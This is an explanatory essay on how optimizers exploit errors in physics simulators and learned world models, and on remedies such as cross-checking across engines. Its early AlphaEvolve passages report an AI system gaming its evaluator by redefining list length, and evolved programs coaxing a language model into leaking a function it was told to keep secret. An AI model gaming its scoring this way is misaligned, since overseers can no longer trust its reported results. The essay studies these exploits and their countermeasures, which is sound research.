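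Sometimes no exact method is available. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) describes a program that tries to prove a property of packing formulas by having a solver look for counterexamples. The proof needs a safety margin. A smaller margin would bring the test closer to the exact property, but it would also make it easier for the solver's tolerances to produce a false counterexample, so the researchers kept the margin fairly large. Exact solvers exist for simpler problems, but not yet for the kind this method uses, and the researchers concede that critics could question the method's rigor.

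Exact arithmetic prevents only exploits that depend on numerical error. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, includes one user's account of the system creating its own kind of list and changing what the length of a list meant. An evaluator that trusted the reported length would have given a false score even with exact numbers. AlphaEvolve's developers had collected common tricks like this, and a language model that checked each experiment for such tricks caught many before the search began. It would be more secure to have the candidate return only plain numbers and to check them with a separate program.

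Georgiev's group met a harder case when part of the evaluator was itself a language model. AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that knew the answer and had been told not to reveal it. The best programs phrased a question so that the model repeated the function in its reply. The researchers then allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers, which stopped the leak. The model still often answered wrongly, especially about complicated functions, and no change to the arithmetic could correct that.

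## Does a simulator that predicts better also mislead less?

Developers usually check a simulator by replaying a recorded motion in it and measuring how much the result differs from the recording. A small difference may be only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for the other behaviors an optimizer will try.

### Why contact is hard to predict

Many of the exploits in earlier sections involve objects touching. Real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps that catch as surfaces slide. Nobody can simulate this at the scale of a robot, as Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, point out, so engines use simpler laws. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, list three for rigid objects:

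- Objects can't overlap. They can push each other but not pull, and the force ends when they separate (the Signorini condition).
- Friction is at most μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient (Coulomb's law).
- Friction on a sliding object points directly against its motion (the maximum dissipation principle).

These laws don't always give a single answer. If a box rests on four corners, the laws determine the total force but not each corner's share. With friction, even the motion after a time step can have several solutions, and for an object wedged between two walls there may be none. When there are several solutions, the result can depend on the solver's starting guess or the order in which it handles the contacts. Extra iterations bring the solver closer to one of the solutions, but they can't show which one would happen in reality.

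The full laws are also hard to solve, so most engines relax at least one of them.

| Engine | What it relaxes | Resulting artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet, ODE, PhysX | The friction limit is a polygon instead of a circle | Friction depends on the direction of sliding |
| MuJoCo, Drake (SAP solver) | Contacts are soft, and sliding objects can feel a force before they touch | Sliding objects lift off, and held objects slowly slip |
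| RaiSim | Friction doesn't point exactly against the motion | Sliding objects lose too little energy |

An engine with a four-sided friction limit restricts the force along each of two axes separately. A foot that pushes diagonally can reach the limit on both axes at once, which gives it √2 times the grip that Coulomb's law allows. Running the solver for longer doesn't remove this extra 41 percent, because the error comes from the shape of the limit. A search for fast runners could in principle favor robots that push off diagonally.

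The lift-off does depend on the time step. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, the sliding object interacts with the floor at a distance of

time step × μ × sliding speed,

or 0.4 millimeters for a 1-millisecond step, a μ of 0.4 and a speed of 1 meter per second. Halving the step halves the distance. In their test a sliding cube bounced and lost the wrong amount of energy. They say it is still under debate whether this matters for robots.

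Softening the contacts guarantees exactly one solution, but it removes static friction. In an example from Beker and colleagues, a pen held between two fingers slides down however hard the fingers press. They still call soft contacts the default choice for reinforcement learning because of their speed and reliability, but recommend the full laws for grasping.

RaiSim was one of the first simulators whose policies worked on real four-legged robots, despite its faulty friction.

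### Tossed cubes and a jumping robot

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three physics engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimeter acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, they used an optimizer to search for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the tosses from their measured starting states.

| Engine | Average position error (share of cube width) | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
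|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

The rotation errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 degrees or more. Drake and Bullet predicted most tosses well, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one had bounced, and this slight difference at impact led it to settle on a different face.

Some tosses were hard for all three engines to predict. Acosta and colleagues found no property that neatly separated these tosses from the rest, though many involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction. Time steps shorter than 1/1480 second didn't improve any engine's predictions.

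Some of the remaining error may be impossible for any simulator to remove. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) explains that when a robot strikes something, vibrations and contacts that aren't quite simultaneous make the moments after the impact unpredictable each time. A simulator that always returns the same outcome for such an impact would let a policy depend on that outcome, even if it were one that can really occur.

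Fitting a simulator to the tosses can also give it the wrong friction. A tilt test put the real friction at 0.18, but Drake matched the tosses best with about half that value and Bullet with twice the measured value. As with the robotic fish's fin, the fitted values probably compensated for other errors in the simulation. With Bullet's fitted value, a robot pushing off the same table would have twice the real grip, which a search could exploit. The error on the tosses wouldn't reveal this, because the extra grip reduced that error.

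Acosta and colleagues also replayed 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. They fed in the measured motor torques and compared the simulated and real motion in the 50 milliseconds around each landing. Both engines predicted the vertical speed of the pelvis very well. The engines did worse when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, because the simulated body twisted more than the real one. This is probably because these engines treat contact as a set of points, which can't resist twisting the way a patch of rubber does.

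The group concluded that simulators can be suitable for designing controllers even for tasks with hard impacts. That is reasonable for landings like the recorded ones, but a search that rewarded quick turns might favor landing on the heels, where the simulated robot turns too easily.

### Newer engines

Some newer engines solve the full contact laws. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that the engine Dojo kept a dropped simulated Atlas humanoid above the floor, while MuJoCo let it sink in by tens of millimeters. Kamino also solves the full laws, and runs many simulations at once on graphics processors. Beker and colleagues caution that methods for the full laws have no general guarantee of reaching a solution.

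These improvements make simulators agree better with physical laws, but whether they match real objects is a separate test. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used motion-capture cameras to record about 1,560 trials, including bouncing balls, sliding cubes, cloth and foam. They measured friction, stiffness and other properties, entered them into Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, and left all other settings at their defaults. None of the three simulators was accurate across all the tests. Errors were largest for sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and solid objects that deform.

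Tuning would probably have helped. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) reports that fitting MuJoCo's contact settings to recordings greatly improved its predictions, though they still didn't fully match the real motion.

Stiffer contacts come closer to the rigid-body laws, but they can make a simulator more misleading. Zhou and colleagues tried MuJoCo on the 300 poses in which PhysX threw the can out of its basket 91 percent of the time. With its usual soft contacts, MuJoCo threw the can out in 5 percent. Stiffening the contacts, by cutting the time MuJoCo takes to remove an overlap from 20 milliseconds to 8, raised the figure to 42 percent.

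*Physical AI* (2026) notes that soft contacts can let a simulated part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. A policy for assembling parts could exploit that, while a policy for dropping cans into baskets would benefit from soft contacts, so one number for contact accuracy can't capture both cases.

### A learned simulator of a walking robot

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, by the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh, is the most direct test of whether better predictions give better policies. The simulator is the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the next state of the four-legged robot ANYmal D from its recent states and joint commands. To train a policy, the network's developers use it in place of a physics engine, running it on its own predictions for 100 steps, or two seconds of motion.

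Small errors can grow during such a run, so a network that is more accurate one step ahead can be less accurate after many steps. Singh trained some networks to predict one step ahead from true states and others to predict eight steps from their own output. The networks trained on one step had about 10 percent less error than the others after one step, but five times as much after 368 steps.

Singh had no real ANYmal and used a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot instead. The developers' policy walked well in it, falling in only one of 80 episodes. Singh then fine-tuned copies of the released network on data from the MuJoCo model, which should have made them better simulators of it, and trained two or three policies in each copy. Singh gave each policy a walking score based on how well it followed commands in MuJoCo. The developers' policy scored 0.94, and standing still scored 0.07. A copy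 counted as a failure if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

All 18 copies predicted unseen walking in MuJoCo more accurately than the released network, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them failed, while the two policies trained in the released network scored 0.61 and 0.57. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates to the network were enough to cause failure. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

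Only two of the 18 copies were more accurate 100 steps ahead, as far as policy training runs the network, so these results don't show that a simulator can be better in every respect and still give worse policies. But the 100-step error didn't clearly predict which simulators would produce walking policies either. Its rank correlation with the walking score was 0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to 0.65.

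Singh also trained networks from scratch on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data. The table compares their prediction errors on unseen MuJoCo data, in the same units. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the developers' policy fell when run inside each network.

| Network | 1 step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps | Falls inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
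| 6 million steps of data | 0.101 | 0.152 | 0.393 | 5.878 | 23% |
| Same data, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The network trained for longer predicted better than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but a policy that walks in MuJoCo often fell when run in it. Policies trained in the other new network never learned to walk, and their simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to one.

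### Exploits and failed training

That last failure came from a fault in the objective and wasn't an exploit in the sense used here. The system has five output heads, separate final layers that each make a prediction, and the reward falls when they disagree. In the new network they disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed anything a policy could earn by walking, so the policy learned to end the episode at once. Singh also found two mistakes in the network's training, which gave too little weight to quantities such as body tilt and covered only about a tenth of the data.

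An earlier pilot gives clearer evidence of exploitation. Its networks were fitted to 10,000 rows of walking without a fall. The three policies trained in them earned high simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, but outside the networks they scored very low and fell every time. A policy trained in the released network earned a lower simulated return, 2.07, but fell in only 10 percent of episodes in MuJoCo.

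Singh explains that the failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the developers' policy, while the policy from the released network had moved 1.9 times as far. The failed policies had left the validated region, and the networks' training data contained no falls.

Singh says the cause is unknown for the 18 fine-tuned copies. Of the 27 policies that failed, 21 fell in more than half of their episodes. These falls could mean that a policy exploited its simulator or that it never learned to walk. Telling which would require comparing each policy's score inside its simulator with its score in MuJoCo.

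The study has other limits. It has one author and covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and nothing ran on hardware. All 18 copies descend from the same network. Training was short, so even the better policies in an earlier round fell in 31 to 45 percent of episodes. The main statistical tests, which Singh had specified in advance, were inconclusive.

### Average error and rare states

Researchers call the underlying problem objective mismatch. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as training a model to predict well and then using it to find actions that earn reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a robot using a model that predicts video. Most pixels show the background, so a model of limited size can lower its average error by predicting the background well and neglecting a small moving object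 that matters much more for the robot's task.

Average error also gives little weight to rare states. Suppose simulator A has an error of 1 in every state, while simulator B has an error of 0.5 in 99.9 percent of recorded states and 100 in the rest. B looks better because its average error over the recorded states is about 0.6. But if B's large errors raise the score, a search may find a policy that spends half its time in those rare states. B's average error under that policy would be about 50, compared with 1 for A.

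Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More* that a policy may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. In their survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to.

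*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a stricter definition of safety, under which a model is exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the reverse of their true order. Leaving aside cases where every policy scores the same, the paper proves that any sufficiently rich set of policies contains such a pair unless the model ranks the whole set correctly. One example of a sufficiently rich set is every small variation on a single policy that sometimes tries each possible action.

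On this definition, making a simulator more accurate almost never makes it unexploitable. But the theorem doesn't imply that an optimizer will find the two policies the simulator ranks in the wrong order, or that choosing the wrong one will lead to much worse performance. The definition treats a reversal between two policies that walk almost equally well the same as one between a policy that walks and one that falls. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed version with a tolerance, and uses it to derive how far ahead one can safely plan with an imperfect model.

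### Measuring error where the optimizer goes

One remedy is to repeat the Spot team's procedure, refitting the simulator to recordings of each new policy. Singh's 6 million steps of data roughly approximated this, since a quarter of them came from 22 earlier policies, many of which fell. The resulting network still produced no walking policy. But this is weak evidence against the method, because there were mistakes in the network's training and it received no further round of data from its own policies.

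Developers can also concentrate new data where the simulator is least certain. *RENEW* (2026) tested this on small mazes, with models trained on 500 recorded moves each and then repaired using 1,600 preference labels (judgments about which of two options is better). Ordinary fine-tuning removed some errors but left the models uncertain in many places. Concentrating the labels on uncertain regions reduced both error and uncertainty further. These results concern the models' predictions and don't show how much less a new search would exploit the repaired models.

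Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator is uncertain. The Robotic World Model's developers use the disagreement among its five heads to set this penalty, and have transferred policies trained this way to hardware. Singh found that the disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly underestimated their size. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68 percent expected if the disagreement were a proper estimate of the error.

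A larger fixed penalty weight would not fix this, because the factor by which the disagreement is too small changes during a run. The factor needed to reach 68 percent was 6.6 after one step and 31 after 100, so a weight that suits the start of a run is much too weak by the end. The disagreement is too small partly because the five heads share most of the network, so they can all make the same mistake with little disagreement.

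The penalty also failed to make the networks fitted to 10,000 rows usable. When Singh rebuilt one of them with five heads, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. Exploits still increase reward when the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty can make standing still or ending the episode the best choice.

Planning only a short way ahead gives errors less time to grow. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that uses a learned model to choose its next action and plans again after every step. Its predicted and actual returns differed little on a task that requires swinging a two-link pendulum upright, over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. *Dream-MPC* suggests that short predictions and constant replanning probably explain this. The result is encouraging but covers only one simple task, and a controller that looks only a short way ahead may miss actions whose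 benefits come later.

Before training in a new simulator, a team can quickly test it by running a policy that is known to work. Singh did this with the developers' policy in the released network and its 18 fine-tuned copies. How well the policy followed commands in each network had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well policies newly trained in that network walked. Ranking the same networks by their prediction error eight steps ahead partly reversed the order. However, the test may only measure how far each copy had drifted from the released network, and a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy to run.

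Developers can also test the winning candidates after the search. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful motions with shorter time steps, tighter tolerances or slightly different contact settings, and discarding any that fail. Like domain randomization, this test could easily miss an exploit that works at every setting, such as one based on the extra diagonal grip of a four-sided friction limit.

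## Do independent simulators fail in the same places?

A second engine might catch that exploit. Suppose a search in Bullet produces a runner that pushes off diagonally to get the extra grip. In RaiSim, which limits friction equally in every direction, the runner would slip and lose its advantage. In ODE, the runner would probably keep its advantage, because ODE uses the same kind of polygon as Bullet. Cross-checking, or scoring one candidate in two or more separately built simulators, helps only if the simulators make different mistakes.

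*Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009) describes an exploit common in simulated walking. Searches often found gaits that drove a foot deep into the floor, and the engine then pushed the foot out so hard that the robot shot forward or upward. Every engine has to correct such overlaps, but each does it differently, so Boeing thought it very unlikely that one gait would benefit from the correction in all of them. The results with cans and baskets fit this argument, since MuJoCo, at its usual settings, seldom ejected the can that PhysX ejected.

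### The chance of a joint failure

Say that a candidate fools an engine if a bug in that engine greatly inflates its score. Let p₁ be the share of candidates that fool the first engine and p₂ the share that fool the second. The share that fool both is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + C,

where C is the covariance of the two failures. It is zero if the engines fail independently and positive if candidates that fool one tend to fool the other.

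If 1 percent of candidates exploit each engine and C is zero, 1 in 10,000 exploits both, so a search over a million candidates would include about 100 such candidates. A third independent engine with the same failure rate would cut the expected number to one.

C can be positive even if the engines' developers never met, because some motions are hard for any engine to simulate. Suppose nine-tenths of candidates move gently and never fool an engine. The other tenth hit the ground hard, and each of these has a separate 10 percent chance of fooling each engine. Overall, 1 percent of candidates still fool each engine, but now 1 in 1,000 fools both. In general, if θ is a candidate's chance of fooling an engine, and p is the average of θ over all candidates, then two separately built engines give

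P(both) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

C is the variance in how difficult the candidates are to simulate. A search can make shared failures more common by changing the mix of candidates. If hard landings score well and become most of the population, 1 candidate in 100 will exploit errors in both engines.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. Supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. Some also proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting any output they agreed on.

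In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

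Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them, though independent failures would have overlapped on fewer than one input on average.

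The students had made similar mistakes without copying each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Var(θ) measures this variation in difficulty. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

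The same counts show that a second program can be very useful without being independent. On average, a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a pair failed together on about 13. That is roughly 36 times as often as independence predicts, but the second program still failed in only about 2 percent of the cases where the first did. Knight and Leveson say that their result covers one small application and doesn't show that the method never works. Their inputs were also random, whereas an optimizer would favor any input that made both programs err to its advantage.

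A team also can't easily prove that two simulators are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Robots don't need to be as reliable, but a team would still have to try about 30,000 random candidates on the real robot, without finding one that fools both engines, to show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 in 10,000 does.

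### What physics engines share

Physics engines have more in common than the students' programs did. Most treat bodies as rigid and contact as a set of points, which is probably why Drake and MuJoCo got Cassie's heel landings wrong in the same way. If a search had exploited that error in Drake, its result could have passed a check in MuJoCo.

Teams also tend to load the same description of the robot into every engine. If it overstates a motor's strength, the motor will be too strong in all of them. The same goes for errors in 3D models of objects, such as the crude padlock in Huber's grasping study. If the model has a part that the real padlock doesn't, a grasp that holds that part could succeed in any engine that loads the model.

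Some simulators also share code, such as NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which both use PhysX. But a shared engine doesn't guarantee the same behavior, as shown by the policies that failed when moved between Habitat and iGibson.

Separately written engines may become easier to get. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. But if one language model wrote every version, the mistakes it tends to make could appear in all of them.

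Boeing evolved controllers in simulation for a 1.3-meter robot submarine, which had to follow the wall of a swimming pool at a distance of one meter. Some of the simulators applied drag and lift formulas directly to the hull, with no moving water. Another used smoothed particle hydrodynamics, which represents water as particles that push on one another. Controllers that did well in several simulators with the same fluid method failed in the pool. Three controllers were each evolved in a single simulator, and all three lost the wall. A controller evolved with both fluid methods followed the wall in five trials, apart from some faulty sonar readings in one of them. The sample is small, but the results suggest that adding a second simulator with the same fluid method protects much less than adding one that models water differently.

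### Training, selecting and testing

How much protection a second engine gives also depends on when a team uses it.

Training in several engines usually maximizes the average score across them. A bug that adds 10 points in one of two engines still adds 5 to the average. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, a bonus of 2.4 was enough to win, so a candidate that exploits this bug would still win.

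Selecting by the worst score is stricter because each candidate gets the lower of its two scores, so exploiting a bug in only one engine doesn't help. If 1 percent of candidates independently exploit each engine, a search of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including one that exploits both engines. A search of a million would include about 100, and if the bugs add 10 points in each engine, one of these candidates will almost certainly win.

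A team can also search in the first engine alone and keep the second for a final test. If the engines fail independently, a winner that exploits the first engine has a 1 percent chance of also exploiting the second, however many candidates the search tried. So a second engine can catch 99 percent of exploits if the team saves it for the final test, but almost none if a large enough search uses both engines. However, a final test only rejects candidates and doesn't guide the search toward better ones.

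Repeated use wears the test out. After a rejection, developers usually change the reward or the random starting point, search again and test the new winner. If every winner is an exploit with a chance q of passing, the chance that at least one has passed after k rounds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The table compares independent engines with the example in which hard landings are difficult for both.

| | Independent engines | Hard landings difficult for both |
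|---|---|---|
| Candidates that fool both, in a search of a million | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an exploit of the first engine passes the second | 1% | 10% |
| Rounds until an exploit has probably passed | 69 | 7 |

If developers keep trying until the second engine overrates something, that engine has effectively become part of the search. A team can avoid this by setting a limit on attempts in advance, or by saving another engine or a trial on the real robot for the end.

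### A second simulator in place of reality

Brussels researchers working on robot swarms have studied final tests most closely. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (2020), Ligot and Birattari generated controllers on one simulation model and scored them on another. The scores dropped even though the second model was no more complex than the first. This is evidence against the common explanation that controllers transfer poorly only because reality is more complex than the simulator. A controller can also depend on the details of a complex simulator.

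Ligot and Birattari had picked the second model by trial and error to reproduce drops in performance already seen on real robots. So in another experiment they sampled many models at random around the first model, and the scores still fell. But these models weren't separately built simulators. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, which uses the same kind of test, explains that the second model runs in the same program, ARGoS, with different noise settings. An exploit of ARGoS's code or equations could therefore work in both models.

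The hand-picked model is also an example of a reused test, because its designers judged it on the data they had used to choose it. Ligot and Birattari (2022) acknowledged this in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* and tested the model on 1,021 controllers that seven earlier studies had run on real robots. The median prediction error was 100 percent of the real score with the model used for design and about 51 percent with the hand-picked model.

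The second model was much less helpful for choosing between controllers than for predicting their scores. When two controllers were compared, its scores correctly identified the one that did better on real robots 54 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the design model and 50 percent for random guessing. Nearly all the improvement in predicted scores came from controllers with evolved neural networks, whose scores on the design model were far too high. For controllers assembled from ready-made behaviors, both models predicted scores about equally well. A second simulator can therefore help detect that a score is too high without showing which candidate is best.

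Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles* reaches a similar conclusion about small self-driving cars. A second simulator gave a useful estimate of real performance but wasn't reliable enough to replace real tests. Training a policy in CARLA, a detailed simulator, and testing it in Duckietown's simpler one worked best. The reverse was much less effective, so the more accurate simulator isn't always the better one for testing.

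### Training in several engines

The best evidence that using several engines can help on real hardware comes from a humanoid robot about 35 centimeters tall. Boeing evolved eight walking gaits in single engines and eight in several engines at once. For the second group, the program put each engine's scores on a common scale and added them. A gait got zero if the robot fell over in any engine.

The real robot walked with all eight gaits developed using several engines, and six did about as well as a hand-designed gait. Of the single-engine gaits, one worked well and another sometimes produced half a step, which Boeing attributed to luck. Even if both count as successes, a difference this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the two methods were equally good.

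One gait optimized in a single physics engine walked steadily in that engine. In another engine, the robot rocked from side to side and fell, while the real robot attempted a step and fell. The second engine correctly predicted a fall but not how it would happen, so cross-checking between engines can expose a bad gait even when neither engine is accurate.

Boeing and Bräunl (2012) argue in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* that the differences between engines provide a realistic range of variation for training. *Bridging the Reality Gap* describes a kick for the Nao humanoid that was evolved in two simulators and transferred with "reasonable fidelity". But Boeing's walking experiment doesn't show that the variation has to come from different engines, because it didn't include gaits evolved in one engine with randomly varied parameters.

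Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *PolySim*, though for a single motion. They trained policies to make a Unitree G1 humanoid imitate recorded movements, then tested them in MuJoCo, which they hadn't used for training. An attempt failed if the average error in the positions of the body parts ever exceeded half a meter. On a motion named "Kobe", a policy trained in Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim succeeded 10 percent of the time. Adding a third engine, Genesis, to the training raised the success rate to 100 percent. Policies trained in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim alone, with randomized parameters, also succeeded 10 percent of the time.

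The improvement was much smaller across all 14 motions, which Lei and colleagues tested without randomized parameters.

| Trained in | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 12% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40% | 100% | 10% |
| All three | 93% | 100% | 56% |

When tested in MuJoCo, the policy trained in all three engines beat the one trained only in Isaac Gym by just 6 points. The policy trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis did far worse than the Isaac Gym one, so the choice of engines can matter more than their number. Training in the engines one after another lowered success in MuJoCo, apparently because the policies forgot what they had learned earlier. A failed transfer doesn't prove that a policy was exploiting its first engine, because the policy may have relied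 on exact timing that differed in the second.

Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture of engines is closer to reality than any single engine, but the proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than the best engine. Suppose a real foot slides 10 centimeters. If one engine predicts 8 and another 13, a mixture can average exactly 10. If three engines predict 12, 13 and 15, the best mixture is the first engine alone, and an equal mixture averages 13.3. Shared errors like these put reality outside the range that the engines cover. The proof also uses the best possible weights, which nobody can know without measurements from the real robot.

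The policies trained in several engines, this time also with randomized parameters, worked on a real G1 robot. Lei and colleagues didn't test single-engine policies on the robot for comparison.

In *PaletteSim*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) did compare policies on a real G1. They trained one neural network on 251,000 simulated trajectories from MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim. Two input numbers control how the network handles contact, and intermediate values blend the four engines' responses. They trained one walking policy in this simulator, drawing new values for the two numbers at the start of each episode, and another in a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. Both policies used the same reward, training settings and randomized physical parameters.

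Over 16 settings on the real robot, the PaletteSim policy's average position error was 25.9 percent lower than the MuJoCo policy's. This is good evidence that PaletteSim produced the better policy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using four engines, because PaletteSim is also a learned simulator and the hardware test included no policy from a version of PaletteSim trained on MuJoCo alone. The lower error also doesn't show that the MuJoCo policy was exploiting its simulator.

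Blending engines can reduce error when their predictions miss in opposite directions. For one recorded box toss, the closest prediction from the original engines missed the landing point by 7.0 millimeters, while a blend fitted to the recordings missed by 0.1. On 85 tosses not used for fitting, the blend's prediction loss was 8.1 percent lower than the best fixed engine setting's. But Son and colleagues note that PaletteSim also lacks effects missing from all four engines, such as bending bodies and play in the motors' gears. A policy that depended on perfectly stiff limbs could therefore do well in every blend.

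### When a cross-check rejects something that works

Running several engines at once need not take much longer than running the slowest. A training iteration in Lei and colleagues' system took 5.0 seconds with all three engines and 4.7 with Genesis alone. But Isaac Gym alone took 2.1 seconds, so a team switching from it to all three would wait more than twice as long. These times don't reflect the extra hardware. Boeing measured total computation and found that two engines needed 1.8 times as much as one, and five about 4.5 times. PaletteSim avoids running four engines during policy training, although its developers first had to generate data from all four. With 1,024 robots, it was 1.6 times as fast as the GPU version of MuJoCo.

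A more serious problem is that an engine may reject a behavior that works in reality. Suppose 1,000 candidates score well in the first engine, but only 100 would work on the real robot and the other 900 are exploits. Suppose also that each additional engine passes 80 percent of the working candidates and 10 percent of the exploits. If the additional engines' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

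| Rule for passing | Working candidates that pass | Exploits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one further engine | 80 | 90 |
| Pass two out of two | 64 | 9 |
| Pass three out of three | 51 | 1 |
| Pass at least two out of three | 90 | 25 |

Without a cross-check, one candidate in ten works. Requiring a pass from all three further engines raises the share that work to about 98 percent, but discards almost half of the working candidates. A majority vote keeps 90 working candidates and lets through 25 exploits, which may be better if trials on the robot are easy to run. Boeing's rule of giving zero to any gait that fell in even one engine is the strictest kind of cross-check.

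The mistakes may not be independent here either. Suppose 20 of the 100 working candidates are running gaits, and every additional engine models running so badly that it rejects all 20. A majority vote then rejects them too, even if each engine passes all the slower gaits. No one has measured how often this happens. Lei's group could have measured it by testing its single-engine policies on the G1, including those that failed in MuJoCo.

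Developers can reduce the loss by rejecting a candidate only when it fails in an engine they have checked on the kind of motion involved. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) reports that different engines do better on different tasks, even after tuning to real data. When engines disagree about a promising candidate, a trial on the real robot can show whether it works and which engine needs correcting.

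## What accuracy costs in the breadth of search

Extra engines in a cross-check, shorter time steps, finer grids and more detailed bodies all use computing time that a team could have used to test more candidates. When computing time is fixed, a more accurate simulator therefore usually means a narrower search, which is less likely to find an exploit even if the simulator still allows one. If an exploit disappears after a team makes its simulator more accurate, the narrower search may be part of the reason.

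### How fast simulators run

The slowest simulator in the earlier experiments, which Lin's group used for its robotic fish, runs at half of real time. Rigid-body engines are much faster. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for a simulated humanoid, runs MuJoCo in steps of one millisecond at 7 to 11 times real time on one processor core. Adding images from three small cameras cuts that to 4 to 6 times real time.

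Graphics cards gain speed by simulating thousands of copies of a scene at once. MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for these cards, stores the states of all the copies together and advances them in parallel (*mjlab*, 2026). *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez et al., 2026) timed simulations of a Unitree G1 humanoid on an ordinary processor and on a graphics card. A single copy ran almost three times as fast on the processor as on the card, but 8,192 copies on the card ran about 46 times as fast as eight on the processor.

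In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) independently tested the speed of seven simulators on a mid-range graphics card. One was Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's current software for training robots. The table converts some of these speeds to a common scale.

| Simulator | What it simulated | Hardware | Simulated seconds per second of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional water flow | Robotic fish | One PC | 0.5 |
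| MuJoCo, 1 ms steps | Humanoid in a household | One processor core | 7 to 11 |
| MuJoCo, 5 ms steps | Eight G1 humanoids | One processor | 166 |
| MuJoCo Warp, 5 ms steps | 8,192 G1 humanoids | One graphics card | about 7,600 |
| Isaac Lab, 10 ms steps | 32,768 Franka arms | One graphics card | about 18,500 |
| Habitat without physics, 1 s steps | A1 robots with depth cameras | Eight graphics cards | about 1,900 |

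The last figure, from Truong and colleagues' experiments, is lower than one might expect because it includes rendering camera images and updating the policy. Rendering and policy updates are also why removing the physics made training only about 23 times as fast, even though it replaced 240 physics steps with one.

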